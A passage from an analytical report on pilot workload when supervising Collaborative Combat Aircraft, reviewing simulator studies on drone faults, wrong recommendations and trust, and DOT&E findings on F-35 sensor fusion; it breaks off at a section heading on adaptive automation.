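Eight does appear in older research on robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many simulated robots one person could control. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people assigned goals to the robots in a search task, and adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. This matches the highest CCA ratio but doesn't support it, because those people were not flying a fighter, and Olsen and Wood thought the number would depend heavily on the task.

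Researchers could measure the limit for CCAs in the same way. Olsen and Goodrich describe two methods. One is to repeat a mission with more and more robots until the results stop improving, which takes many trials. The other is to give people more robots than they can use and count how many are working effectively at any moment. The second looks much more practical because so few fighter pilots are available. If pilots in a simulator had eight CCAs but usually kept only three usefully occupied, that would be fairly strong evidence against a ratio of eight.

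### What the flights of 2025 and 2026 tested

Flight tests have so far concentrated on whether the equipment works. An F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone over Nevada in October 2025, mainly to test whether the two aircraft could communicate reliably, according to Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot*. In a second exercise, in February 2026, the pilot commanded the MQ-20 through tactical maneuvers, route changes, a combat air patrol and a simulated engagement. Air Force Times reported that an FQ-42 prototype also carried out commands for more than four hours that month, but the operator was on the ground.

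Crewed fighters began flying alongside both CCA designs in the summer of 2026. D'Urso notes that the fighters did not control the drones on those flights, and Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, wrote that actual teaming trials were still to come. A fighter pilot first directed one of the new CCAs in early October, when an F-22 flew with a YFQ-44A, the Fury prototype.

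Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the Air Force called the F-22 pilot an airborne "quarterback". With a single drone, however, the pilot never has to choose which drone should do a job or keep one waiting while dealing with another. The flight could therefore test the drone's software, but not how many drones a pilot can handle. The CCAs that flew in formation in November did operate as a group, but that flight tested their own flying and tactics.

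No workload data from these flights appear to have been published, though the Air Force may well have collected some. It has a unit suited to the job, set up to work out tactics and procedures for CCAs before pilots have to manage them in operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* describes the unit's Fury sorties in 2026.

So far, the public evidence from flights consists mostly of remarks by people involved. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, flew in a jet with a tablet for controlling a drone. In a 2024 podcast quoted by The War Zone, he said that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons, while also thinking about the drone. This is one person's impression, but his company builds one of the two CCAs and had little to gain from exaggerating the difficulty.

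## What faulty wingmen and wrong recommendations do to workload

In most of the simulations and flights described so far, the drones did roughly what their pilots told them, but real ones will sometimes fail. On April 6, 2026, a prototype of the FQ-42 crashed shortly after takeoff. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company changed the software, and the FQ-42 was flying again by late May.

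A pilot supervising from another jet could probably have done nothing about that fault and would just have had one fewer wingman. The faults that give the pilot extra work are those that leave a drone flying but doing the wrong thing.

### One exception from start to finish

Suppose an F-22 pilot orders one of four CCAs to attack an enemy fighter, but the CCA turns away. It may have a fault, or it may have lost its datalink, run low on fuel or found a better angle to attack from.

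The pilot first has to notice the turn, which requires regular glances at a display. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was correctly identified by 34 percent of participants and the false alarm by 67 percent. A miss is presumably harder to spot because nothing appears on the screen to attract attention. By that logic, a drone that turns the wrong way is easier to catch than one that flies past an enemy without reporting it.

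The people who caught the failures had looked at the central feed longer and returned to it more often, so catching them took attention. A pilot in a fight has less attention to spare. *Teammates Instead of Tools* summarizes research suggesting that operators may neglect to monitor automated teammates when another task keeps them busy. The pilot is therefore most likely to miss the drone's odd turn while evading a missile or talking on the radio.

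Working out the cause of a fault takes thought, and thought already made up more than half of the peak load in Andrews's model. The pilot has to compare the drone's behavior with its orders, fuel, weapons, datalink and any nearby threats. The pilot also has to decide whether the other three drones have the same problem, since aircraft of one type are likely to run the same software.

The quickest remedy is to repeat the order. If that doesn't work, the pilot can steer the drone turn by turn, which takes much longer, or send another drone and leave that second drone's job undone. *Teammates Instead of Tools* notes that workload can rise as an autonomous teammate becomes less reliable, because operators take more manual control. They may also perform poorly when they take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined people who had to take a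 task back from automation. With the less automated of two versions, participants who felt a heavier workload than others were less accurate, and participants responded more slowly when their own workload was higher than usual.

After dealing with the drone, the pilot still has to find out what has happened in the rest of the battle. If the episode took 45 seconds, two jets flying toward each other at 450 knots each would have closed by about 11 nautical miles. The pilot has also not been watching the other three drones. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that when people operated uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task, their situation awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose, although the relationship varied considerably from person to person. A pilot who has just handled one fault may therefore be less able to notice the next.

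*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance, Workload* (2025) measured how automation failures affect a person's main task. Twenty students used a joystick to keep a crosshair on a target while automation did three other jobs. In each six-minute trial, the automation failed for up to three separate minutes, on one, two or all three jobs, and the students had to do the failed jobs by hand. When it failed for two or three minutes, they tracked the target less accurately and reported more workload than when it never failed. A single minute of failure had no detectable effect on accuracy or reported workload, but it lowered their trust in the automation.

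The researchers also concluded that failures raised workload by reducing trust, because the direct effect of failures was no longer significant once they controlled for trust. This is probably not the whole explanation. The students rated trust and workload at the same time, so the analysis can't establish which changed first, and doing three extra jobs by hand probably felt like more work regardless of its effect on trust.

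### One bad aircraft among four

A faulty drone would add much more to the pilot's workload if it made the pilot check all the others as well. Psychologists use the term "pull-down effect" for cases where one unreliable part of a system lowers people's trust in the rest. Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory and two contractors tested this effect in a 2024 experiment, which the laboratory later used as the starting point for its study of mixed CCA teams.

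*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some active and some retired, each flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. They had to watch four CCAs for errors, report anything unusual, and choose one of the four to strike a ground target. One CCA was faulty in four of the scenarios and none were in the other two, so each pilot observed 24 aircraft, four of them faulty.

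The faulty aircraft took significantly more mental effort than the reliable ones, but it did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. This is fairly good news for CCAs because it suggests that experienced pilots can focus their extra checking on the faulty aircraft, so one bad drone mostly adds work for that drone and not for all four. The researchers also gave some teams different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to help the pilots tell the drones apart, but this had no clear effect.

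Dolan reports that workload rose but not by how much, so it is hard to say whether the increase would matter in a fight. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a small pull-down effect. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the findings and warned against relying on a single study.

The pilots had good reason to expect faults, because their task included looking for errors and two in three scenarios contained a faulty aircraft. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much a fault adds to the workload of a pilot who is looking for one than of whether a pilot busy with other tasks would notice it.

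Pilots also may not always be right to keep trusting the other three drones. They should if the first drone has battle damage, but if the fault is in software that all four share, they should trust all of them less. A pilot who blames only the first drone could be unprepared if a second one fails.

Pilots who trusted a CCA more also reported less workload. Faults could explain this pattern, because a faulty aircraft both loses the pilot's trust and takes more work to supervise. The correlation therefore doesn't show that raising trust would make supervision easier.

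### When the advice is wrong

A pilot can see when a drone flies strangely, but a wrong recommendation can look exactly like a right one. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a drone that rapidly offers its supervising pilot a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. The pilot might not notice the error in the rush.

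Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested the effects of wrong recommendations in an F-16 simulator. They work for CAE, which sells simulators and training and paid for the study. CAE has an interest in showing that its equipment is useful for this kind of research, but it has no obvious stake in how badly people cope with wrong advice.

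Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defenses, directing four CCAs from a tablet in the cockpit. Each mission had five tracks, some real targets and some decoys. For each track, software combined the CCAs' sensor readings into one confidence score from 0 to 100 percent. Participants were to treat a score above 80 as a recommendation to attack. They could also open the readings from individual CCAs to check the combined score. After each decision, a message showed whether they had been right.

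The experimenters made some of the scores wrong. One mission had only correct scores and one had only wrong ones. A third began with three wrong scores and ended with two correct ones, and a fourth did the reverse. This description follows the paper's text, but its table of missions gives a different pattern for two of the four. For their analysis, Scielzo and Lin grouped the missions by whether the first scores were correct or wrong.

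Trust averaged 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the missions that started well and 2.37 in those that started badly. Participants followed fewer recommendations in the bad missions, so they were not accepting the scores blindly. But they also identified fewer tracks correctly, and the effect was large. Being able to check the readings did not fully protect them from wrong scores, even though they learned the truth after every decision. A pilot in combat may not learn for hours, or ever, whether a target was real, and so would have much less chance to discover that the scores were bad.

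Trust also depended heavily on how a mission began. When the quality of the scores changed partway through a mission, participants' trust did not change significantly, though it reset at the start of the next one. A pilot whose wingmen give good advice for the first few minutes may therefore keep trusting them after the wingmen's sensors have been jammed or fooled.

The study is much less informative about workload. The experimenters made two of the missions harder by turning some fishing boats hostile, so that participants had to fly around them. This had little effect, and Scielzo and Lin suggest that the boats may not have been demanding enough. In one of those harder missions, people who reported more workload followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer tracks correctly, but this pattern did not appear in the other three missions. Scielzo and Lin do not report whether wrong scores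 raised workload. They also do not report how often participants opened the individual readings, which would have helped to show how much work the wrong scores added.

### The price of checking

The combined score saves work because the pilot doesn't have to compare what four aircraft have detected. The pilot can still open the individual readings, but checking all four sets for all five tracks means looking at twenty sets and doing by hand much of what the software was supposed to do. Never opening them avoids that work but leaves the software's errors uncorrected when weapons are used.

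People seem to check software's suggestions often when they have time. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier CAE experiment in which 28 people directed four or eight drones in a simulated search for tornado survivors. The software suggested flight paths, some of which led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants read 81 percent of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding what to do. Reading them helped people accept good suggestions much more often than poor ones, but they still accepted some poor ones.

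Poor suggestions at the start of a mission also led participants to reject more of the good ones. They rejected an average of 2.68 good suggestions over the mission, compared with 2.05 when it began with good suggestions. Early errors can therefore reduce how much workload automation relieves, even after it has started working properly.

Hartzler and colleagues believe that people checked so often because they were not very busy. They cite earlier research in which operators with little spare capacity had to abandon other tasks to double-check the automation. A fighter pilot would usually have little spare capacity too, so checking four recommendations in five is probably unrealistic in combat.

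*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports how long aircrew take to check one statement from a drone. Forty French military aircrew, with an average age of 24, flew a fast jet low over the ground in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, the cockpit display showed a target and a reference point, with a drone's statement about where one lay relative to the other. The aircrew had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct.

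On the first flight, participants took between 7.5 and 7.9 seconds on average and got about half of the answers wrong. Half of the statements were false, so guessing would have been about as accurate. The next day, those who had practiced the task for 45 minutes took 6.0 seconds and got 25 percent wrong, while those who hadn't practiced took 7.1 seconds and got 43 percent wrong. The puzzles were deliberately tricky, and older pilots using familiar displays might do much better. Still, a check can take several seconds and be too inaccurate to be worth making.

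### Whether reliable wingmen solve the problem

Supporters of CCAs can reply that these problems matter only if the drones go wrong often, and that good ones rarely will. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much that reliability would help.

The simulated battles behind Andrews's model lasted about 510 seconds, and pilots gave about 15 orders in each. Suppose that the pilot makes one check for every order, either of the proposal behind it or of how the drone carries it out, and that each check takes 6 seconds, as it did for the French aircrew who had practiced. Suppose also that every fault takes 45 seconds to diagnose, correct and recover from, which is an invented figure. The expected time in seconds that the pilot spends on checks and faults is then:

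15 × (6 + 45 × fault rate)

For a pilot who never checks, the 6 drops out.

| Share of orders that go wrong | Chance of at least one fault in a battle | Time spent if the pilot checks everything | Time spent if the pilot checks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 225 seconds (44% of the battle) | 135 seconds (26%) |
| 5% | 54% | 124 seconds (24%) | 34 seconds (7%) |
| 1% | 14% | 97 seconds (19%) | 7 seconds (1%) |
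| 0.1% | 1.5% | 91 seconds (18%) | 1 second (0.1%) |

The second row is probably closest to the simulated battles, in which a drone refused an order or the pilot overrode it about once every 20 orders.

The reply is right that recovery time falls from more than two minutes per battle to almost nothing. But a pilot who keeps checking everything still spends 18 percent of the battle checking, however reliable the drones are. Cutting the drones' failure rate from 1 percent of orders to 0.1 percent saves that pilot only six seconds, and the pilot would have to check less to save much more.

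The work is also spread unevenly across battles. At a fault rate of 1 percent, six battles in seven have no faults. In the other one, the pilot suddenly loses 45 seconds or more, quite possibly at the worst moment.

The last column makes never checking look better than it is, because a fault that goes unnoticed for a while will probably take longer to fix. The fault may also do worse damage than lost time if the drone has fired at the wrong aircraft.

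How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. If a 6-second check catches three-quarters of faults, and 1 percent of orders are faulty, checking is worthwhile only when a missed fault would do at least as much harm as losing 800 seconds of the pilot's attention (6 / (0.75 × 0.01) = 800), which is longer than the whole battle. Few wasted maneuvers do that much harm, but an attack on a friendly or civilian aircraft is far worse. A sensible pilot would therefore check what the drones are about to shoot at and let most maneuvers go unchecked. In the simulated battles, about seven orders in 15 were attacks, so checking only those would take 42 seconds, or 8 percent of the battle.

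Even this policy requires accurate checks. Suppose the pilot makes as many mistakes as the French aircrew did after practice, and is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad proposals. If 1 percent of proposals are bad, the pilot will reject about 33 good ones for every bad one caught. Real pilots who knew the software was nearly always right would want stronger evidence before overruling it, so they would reject fewer good proposals but let more of the bad ones through.

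The calculation also assumes that pilots catch the same share of faults however rare the faults are, which probably overestimates how many rare faults they catch. Mackworth's vigilance experiments suggest otherwise, as does a study cited in *The Impact of Automation Failure*. In that study, instrument-rated pilots in a simulated moon landing identified failures better as failures became more frequent. In the experiment by Sibley and colleagues, people who missed the automation's failures trusted it more afterward. A pilot who misses one rare fault may therefore check less and be more likely to miss the next.

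If 5 percent of orders went wrong and pilots caught three-quarters of the faults, they would overlook about 12 faults in every 1,000 orders. If only 1 percent of orders went wrong but pilots caught just a third of the faults, which is about the share of people who caught the miss in that experiment, they would overlook nearly 7. The drones would fail one-fifth as often, but the number of uncaught faults would fall by only about half.

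## What the sensor-fusion cockpits of the F-22 and F-35 show

No squadron has yet fought alongside CCAs, so calculations about faulty drones depend on guesses. Sensor fusion has a longer record. This software combines reports from several sensors into one set of tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. Lockheed Martin's designers said that in the F-35 it would take over the laborious job of working out who is where and leave the pilot free to think about tactics. DARPA now says nearly the same about autonomy.

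The older F-22 also has a fused display, but most of the useful public evidence concerns the F-35.

### From sensor manager to tactician

In older fighters, each new sensor came with its own display and controls, and the pilot combined the reports mentally. Skaff (2013), a former F-16 pilot who became Lockheed Martin's principal engineer for the F-35's pilot interface, writes that this reduced the pilot to a "sensor manager" with little time for tactics. An officer who flew in the back seat of the F-15E told Skaff that the job involved scanning separate displays for radar, electronic warfare and the datalink. The officer adjusted the sensors, built a mental picture of the battle and described it to the pilot. The four back-seaters in a formation also compared their pictures by voice. According to Skaff, experienced officers did this extremely well, but it took them hundreds of hours to learn.

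A pilot flying alone had similar work and nobody to share it with. Lemons, Carrington and colleagues (2018) recall in *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* that pilots running an intercept spent minutes setting the radar's scan, tilt and gain while watching several displays. Like Skaff's essay, the paper comes from Lockheed Martin.

Many older fighters now put everything on one screen, but the screen fills up because every sensor and datalink draws its own mark for the same aircraft. Skaff remembers flying an F-16 against fighters that had just received a new datalink. It showed their pilots the speed, altitude and heading of every aircraft, friend or foe, on top of the radar display. The pilots stared at the screen and forgot about the fight outside the window. Skaff's side joked afterward that "they died with more SA [situation awareness] than anyone", but the extra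 information had made them less aware of the aircraft that were about to shoot them down.

Fusion was supposed to avoid this by merging the marks so that each aircraft appears once. Lemons and colleagues describe the aim as returning the pilot to "the role of tactician". DARPA's battle manager would do much the same job.

### How several reports become one track

The F-35 has a radar, receivers that pick up other radars' signals, an infrared targeting camera, six more infrared cameras that together cover every direction, and a communications system that helps identify other aircraft. It also receives tracks and measurements from other aircraft over two datalinks. Lemons and colleagues explain what the software does with this data.

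The fusion software starts by associating each sensor report with a track. A radar return from an aircraft 40 miles ahead might come from an object the system is already tracking or from a new one. The software has to determine which before it can use the report for anything else.

It then estimates the object's position and velocity, and how accurate that estimate is. Several sensors together can produce a better estimate than any one of them. In Skaff's example, an infrared sensor measures an aircraft's direction very accurately but its distance poorly, while the radar measures distance very accurately and direction only fairly well. The software combines the infrared sensor's direction with the radar's distance. This can make a large difference at long range. If the radar's direction is wrong by 1 degree, an aircraft 40 nautical miles away will appear 0.7 nautical miles to one side of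 its true position. An infrared sensor with an error of 0.1 degrees would put it off by only about 400 feet.

To identify an object, the software estimates whether it is friendly or hostile, its class and its type, and gives a level of confidence. It also checks the evidence against a rule that sets how much is needed to declare the object hostile under the rules of engagement. The pilot can program this rule in advance.

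About once a second, the software ranks the tracks by priority and checks whether each is accurate and complete enough. If something is missing, another part of the system chooses a sensor and a way of using it to fill the gap, while keeping some sensor time for finding new objects. For example, it might point the radar along the infrared sensor's line of sight to measure a missing distance. The new measurement goes back to the start of the process.

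Finally, the pilot sees one symbol for the track on a large display. Enemies are red diamonds, friendly aircraft are green circles and suspects are yellow squares. The system also shares its information with other F-35s, each of which builds its own picture from everyone's data.

These cockpits save pilots two kinds of work. Merging the sensor reports saves them from comparing displays, which is mostly a matter of memory and thought. Automatic control of the sensors saves them from deciding where to look and adjusting the equipment. The second saving gets less attention but may be just as valuable, because the pilot doesn't have to order or approve anything. Skaff says the system does this in the background, "without pilot involvement".

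### One aircraft shown as two

Fusion can go wrong at the first step. Suppose an F-35's radar puts an enemy fighter at one point, and a report from a wingman puts the same fighter 2 nautical miles away. A common way to decide whether two reports describe the same object is to divide the gap between them by their combined uncertainty:

gap / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two reports. The software merges the reports if the result is below some limit, such as 3. (The numbers are invented, and the F-35's own rule is bound to be more complicated.)

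If each report has a typical error of 0.5 miles, the result is 2 / 0.71, or 2.8, and the software correctly shows one aircraft. If the wingman's system understates its error as 0.2 miles, the result rises to 2 / 0.54, or 3.7, and the software starts a second track. The pilot then sees two red diamonds for one enemy, even though neither reported position has changed.

Raising the limit to 4 would fix this case, but two real fighters flying 2 miles apart could then appear as one, which is worse. Designers have to balance false aircraft against missing aircraft, and most pilots would presumably prefer a few false ones to a missing one.

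A false aircraft still takes up the pilot's attention. The pilot may prepare for an enemy that doesn't exist, ask the formation about it on the radio or waste a missile on it. To find out whether it is real, the pilot might have to compare the individual sensors' readings, which is the work fusion was meant to remove. The system may also point its sensors at the false track, because it tries to collect more data on poorly measured objects.

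Lemons and colleagues report that the amount and detail of the data arriving from other F-35s was one of the biggest challenges in designing the aircraft's fusion software. The designers had to keep false and duplicate tracks from cluttering the display. Lockheed Martin aimed the last few software versions of the main development phase, which ended in April 2018, at reducing this clutter. The paper doesn't give the number of false tracks before or after those changes, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

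### What pilots and designers say

Pilots who have used both kinds of cockpit tend to praise fusion. The most specific account comes from Scott McLaren, who moved from the F-16 to the F-35. Defense.info's *Scott “Shark” McLaren on F-35 Sensor Fusion*, based on a 2018 conversation, describes him as a U.S. Air Force test pilot. He said an F-16 pilot needs almost all of a ten-minute engagement to build a good picture of the battle, while the F-35 presents one in less than a minute.

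McLaren also explained why the old way was so hard. F-16 pilots get much of their information by radio. Each time they listen or ask a question, they have to stop building their mental picture of the situation, and even the best pilots lose some of it. This explanation is plausible and fits the spikes in workload that radio calls caused in Andrews's model.

His times, though, are round numbers from a conversation, and nobody seems to have measured them. The article later uses eight minutes for the F-16 pilot instead of nearly ten. His times are best read as an experienced pilot's estimate that fusion saves a great deal of time.

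Other testimony supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. An editor's note to Skaff's essay quotes Lt. Col. Berke, who had flown both the F-22 and the F-35, calling whoever designed the F-35's cockpit a genius. His praise doesn't show how busy he was. The Runway, an Australian air force website, summarizes a magazine article in which an unnamed F-35 pilot said that fusion reduced workload and left the pilot with spare capacity, so that remark has passed through two writers.

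Skaff claims that the shared picture makes pilots deadlier and harder to shoot down without increasing their workload. He knows the cockpit better than almost anyone, but he was describing his own product for his employer. SLDinfo's *Shaping a Manageable Workload for the Pilot* (2012), an unsigned article written in the voice of the design team, is more persuasive because Lockheed Martin had little reason to make up what it says. It says that the original goal, about fifteen years earlier, was "low workload". The team came to understand that this might not be possible in every phase of a mission and was unrealistic in an area full of targets and modern threats, so it changed the goal to a "manageable" workload for one pilot.

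The change matters because the team still believed that fusion worked. It had concluded that even a pilot with a much better picture could be very busy when the picture contained a lot. Advocates of CCAs might want to make the same change before pilots do.

The testimony makes it quite likely that fusion removed a lot of tedious work. It can't show how much attention was left over, because none of these people measured it and they were comparing two aircraft that differ in many other ways.

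### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) tests weapons independently of the companies that build them. Its report on the F-35's main operational tests (DOT&E, 2024) describes 89 mission trials in real aircraft and 64 in a simulator, held between 2018 and 2023. After these trials, pilots rated their average and peak workload from 1 (nothing to do) to 7 (overloaded). The best score on this scale is 4 (busy), because DOT&E regards too little work as a risk too.

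The pilots returned 286 workload ratings after flights and 316 after simulator sessions, far more data from qualified pilots than any of the CCA experiments collected. These ratings are the best evidence on whether fusion leaves pilots with a manageable workload, but the Pentagon removed them from the public version of the report. It also removed the pilots' ratings of how well the F-35 helped them keep track of enemy aircraft.

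In April and May 2018, F-35 pilots using software version 30R00 practiced strike coordination and reconnaissance, in which a pilot searches an area for ground targets, ranks them and passes them to other aircraft to attack. A mobile missile launcher might come first, for example, followed by artillery and then armored vehicles. DOT&E found that the F-35 had no suitable way to keep a list of these targets, which contributed to high workload. Pilots could mark individual points, but the aircraft had no list showing all the targets together with editable notes. Pilots often kept the list by hand on a pad strapped to the leg.

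This finding comes from only six trials of early software, and a later version may have added such a list. But the pilot was choosing targets, setting priorities and assigning targets to others, which is very close to what DARPA wants a battle manager to do. The F-35 had advanced software for finding and tracking objects, but the pilot used a pencil to work out what to do about them. Designers had automated the work of managing sensors much more thoroughly than they had supported the pilot's new work as a tactician.

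The trials in real aircraft also gave pilots artificially clear missile warnings. Testers could not fire live missiles at them, so software added simulated ones to the F-35's displays. The simulation modeled sensor tracking as perfect and showed a radar track even when the radar was on standby. DOT&E concluded that the simulated warnings were very probably much better than those pilots would get in combat. Any workload ratings from those flights may be too favorable, since pilots had fewer doubtful warnings to think about.

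Software faults also added to pilots' work. Between December 2018 and September 2019, the test squadrons flew with software version 30R02.04. DOT&E reports that faults in flight frequently disabled or degraded systems the mission depended on. Sometimes the pilot had to reset a system in the air. The aircraft did not record these resets automatically, and reporting them afterward was cumbersome, so testers could not determine how much the resets affected reliability.

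Across the U.S. fleet in that period, the Air Force's version of the F-35 had a 13.6 percent chance, on a two-and-a-half-hour flight, of a failure that would affect at least one of its missions. That is about one flight in seven, and nearly twice the 7 percent that the requirement allowed. The figure gives only a rough idea of the problem because it covers all kinds of failure. Many were in hardware, and some would not have mattered to the mission the pilot was flying. Still, a pilot whose fused picture disappears for a minute has to deal with the fault and rebuild the picture at the same time.

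The program planned software updates every six months to fix old problems and add new capabilities. DOT&E found that these updates often destabilized functions that had already worked. The program never released version 30R05 to squadrons because it had significant unresolved problems. By early 2024, after more than two years of development testing, version 30R08 was still introducing new faults into older functions.

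DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* (fiscal year 2024) reports that operational testers stopped testing 30R08 in February 2024 because of two critical deficiencies and poor stability. Lockheed Martin also had trouble getting software to run properly on new computers and cockpit displays. For a year, the services refused to accept aircraft with the new equipment. In July 2024 they began accepting them with reduced software that lacked combat functions older F-35s already had. DOT&E did not expect full operational tests of the new configuration until the middle or end of fiscal 2026.

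These reports don't give the number of faults that involved fusion, so they aren't evidence that fusion was failing in 2024. They do show that software can need years of fixes after the first squadrons start to rely on it, and that a fix in one part can cause a fault in another. Pilots have to keep learning which functions they can currently trust. With CCAs, they will probably have to do this for several aircraft instead of one.

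### The missing comparison

Neither the public test reports nor the testimony compares how busy the same pilots are on the same mission with and without fusion, so this evidence doesn't show whether fusion makes them less busy.

DOT&E originally planned 18 trials to compare F-35s with older fighters in matched missions, with F-16s fighting enemy aircraft and air defenses and F/A-18s attacking ground targets. In May 2018 the office's director cut the 18 trials to two because of their cost and their effect on schedules and operations. Those two trials did not produce enough usable data for a comparison.

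Testers compared the F-35 with the A-10, an older attack aircraft, and reported the results separately in 2022. The missions were supporting ground troops, directing other aircraft that were doing so, and rescuing downed crews. DOT&E says success in such missions doesn't depend on the F-35's newer capabilities, so the comparison is a poor test of fusion's benefits.

Even all 18 trials would not have cleanly isolated the effect of fusion on workload, because the F-35 is also stealthier than the F-16 and has different sensors. If its pilots had been less busy, the reason might have been that fewer enemies could see and shoot at them. The same problem affects the exercise result that Lemons and colleagues cite, in which F-35s destroyed 20 aircraft for each one they lost in simulated combat. That result is impressive for the aircraft as a whole, but it doesn't show how much fusion contributed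 or how hard the pilots were working.

Researchers could answer the question much more cheaply in a simulator. Pilots would fly the same aircraft with the same sensors against the same enemy, sometimes with fused tracks and sometimes with separate displays, while doing a second task that measured their spare capacity. They would need enough practice with both, because F-35 pilots who had never used separate displays would make fusion look better than it is.

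### Where the saved effort went

If McLaren is right, fusion saves an F-35 pilot eight or nine minutes in every ten. According to the Defense.info article, the pilot can spend nine minutes preparing for the mission and on "distributed operations", which means helping other aircraft and forces spread across the battle. The F-35 pilot is therefore still busy for all ten minutes, as the F-16 pilot was, though the work is probably more useful.

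Fusion still saves the pilot work, and an air force may well prefer that pilots spend their effort on tactics rather than on managing sensors. But if a commander fills the freed time with new duties, the pilot has no more spare capacity than before when something goes wrong.

The new duties go well beyond the pilot's own aircraft. McLaren says that F-35 pilots can send targets to others and now have to learn how to influence the battle for the commander. The F-35 also replaces several kinds of aircraft, so its pilots inherited several kinds of mission. Their training did not always keep up. The Marine Corps planned for its F-35 pilots to control other aircraft supporting ground troops, but DOT&E had to cancel two planned trials of this mission because the service had not yet trained any F-35 pilots for it.

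Better software also encourages designers to collect more data. Lemons and colleagues write that the F-35 collects more information about its surroundings than any fighter before it. Fusion allowed designers to add sensors and datalinks without adding displays, but the software then had to process the extra data. The clutter from other F-35s' data arose partly because fusion had made it easier to add the datalinks that carried it.

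The evidence on training is more mixed. McLaren says an F-16 pilot takes about two years to progress from basic flying to being comfortable with the aircraft's different missions. F-35 pilots, he says, can spend less of their training on building a picture of the situation and more on using it. He doesn't say that training takes longer overall, and none of the figures here show that it does. Skaff expects fusion to help beginners in particular, because a new pilot sees the same picture as one with 1,000 hours in the jet, though the new pilot won't understand it as well.

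Training pilots less in building the picture has the drawback Bainbridge warned about. If fusion fails, pilots who have only flown the F-35 can't fall back on years of doing the job themselves, the way former F-16 pilots can.

Some of the work also moved to other people. The F-35 identifies enemy radars by comparing their signals with a file that specialists prepare from intelligence before the mission. If the file is wrong or out of date, the software can mislabel a threat with high confidence. Pilots have to prepare too, and DOT&E found through interviews that training on the F-35's mission-planning system was unacceptable, partly because the system was hard to use. Measuring workload only in the cockpit would miss both kinds of preparation.

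Supporters of CCAs hope pilots can direct the drones with the attention that better cockpits have freed. But an F-35 pilot who already uses that attention to pass targets to other aircraft would have to give up some of that work to direct drones. The conflict would be smaller if the drones were the aircraft receiving the targets, since the two jobs would then overlap.

### How far the comparison with a wingman holds

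Sensor fusion and CCAs are both meant to take detailed work away from the pilot, and both depend on software that the pilot can't easily check. Supporters of both expect the pilot to become a better tactician. But a CCA takes actions, while fusion mostly gives the pilot information.

Fusion also acts when it points a sensor, so the difference isn't absolute. But if it points the radar at the wrong place, it can correct the mistake about a second later, and the pilot may never know. A drone that flies the wrong way for a minute at 450 knots is 7.5 nautical miles out of position and may have used fuel it needs to get home. If it fires at the wrong aircraft, nobody can undo the shot. A pilot can sensibly leave sensor pointing to the software and still want to watch what a drone does.

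Fusion also processes every track by the same rules, without orders from the pilot, whereas each CCA needs a task that depends on what the pilot is trying to achieve. Software could propose tasks, but the pilot would then have to judge the proposals. In the F-35 trials, DOT&E reported high workload in the mission that came closest to giving orders, in which pilots ranked targets and assigned them to others.

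Fusion also reduces the number of things a pilot has to think about, since it can combine five reports of one aircraft into one track. But four CCAs add four aircraft to the display, each with its own position, fuel, weapons and orders.

The comparison holds best for the information that CCAs send back. If the fusion software can merge their reports with everything else, the pilot gets a wider view of the battle without having to look at four more sensor displays. A pilot probably needs that fused picture to direct several drones at all. An F-16 pilot who spent most of the fight working out where everyone was would have little time left to command drones.

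More reports also mean more chances for a false aircraft to appear on the display. Suppose each of four CCAs reports on the same four enemies, and 2 percent of reports wrongly start a new track. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false aircraft is 28 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 0.28), compared with 8 percent for a single CCA. Four CCAs with the same sensors and software might all make the same mistake, which would be harder to catch because their agreement would look like confirmation. CAE's experiment with a single confidence score for four drones showed how badly people can perform when merged information is wrong.

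A false track becomes more serious when a drone can act on it. The pilot of an F-35 flying alone sees an extra diamond on the display and decides whether to believe it. A drone with an order to attack might already be on its way. The pilot then has to work out whether the enemy exists and, if it doesn't, recall the drone and give it another task.

Fusion also relieved pilots of work they were already doing, such as comparing displays and adjusting radars. But most of the work of supervising CCAs will be new, because a pilot who has been flying alone has no drones to direct.

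## Design and training measures meant to lighten supervision

Researchers have looked for ways to make directing the drones less work. Most of their ideas change the cockpit, for example by adding software that takes over a task from a busy pilot or points out something the pilot has missed, while others involve training the pilot. All of these measures have some evidence behind them, but very little of it comes from fighter pilots. Most of the measures also give the pilot or someone on the ground something new to do.

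### Automation that switches on when the pilot is busy

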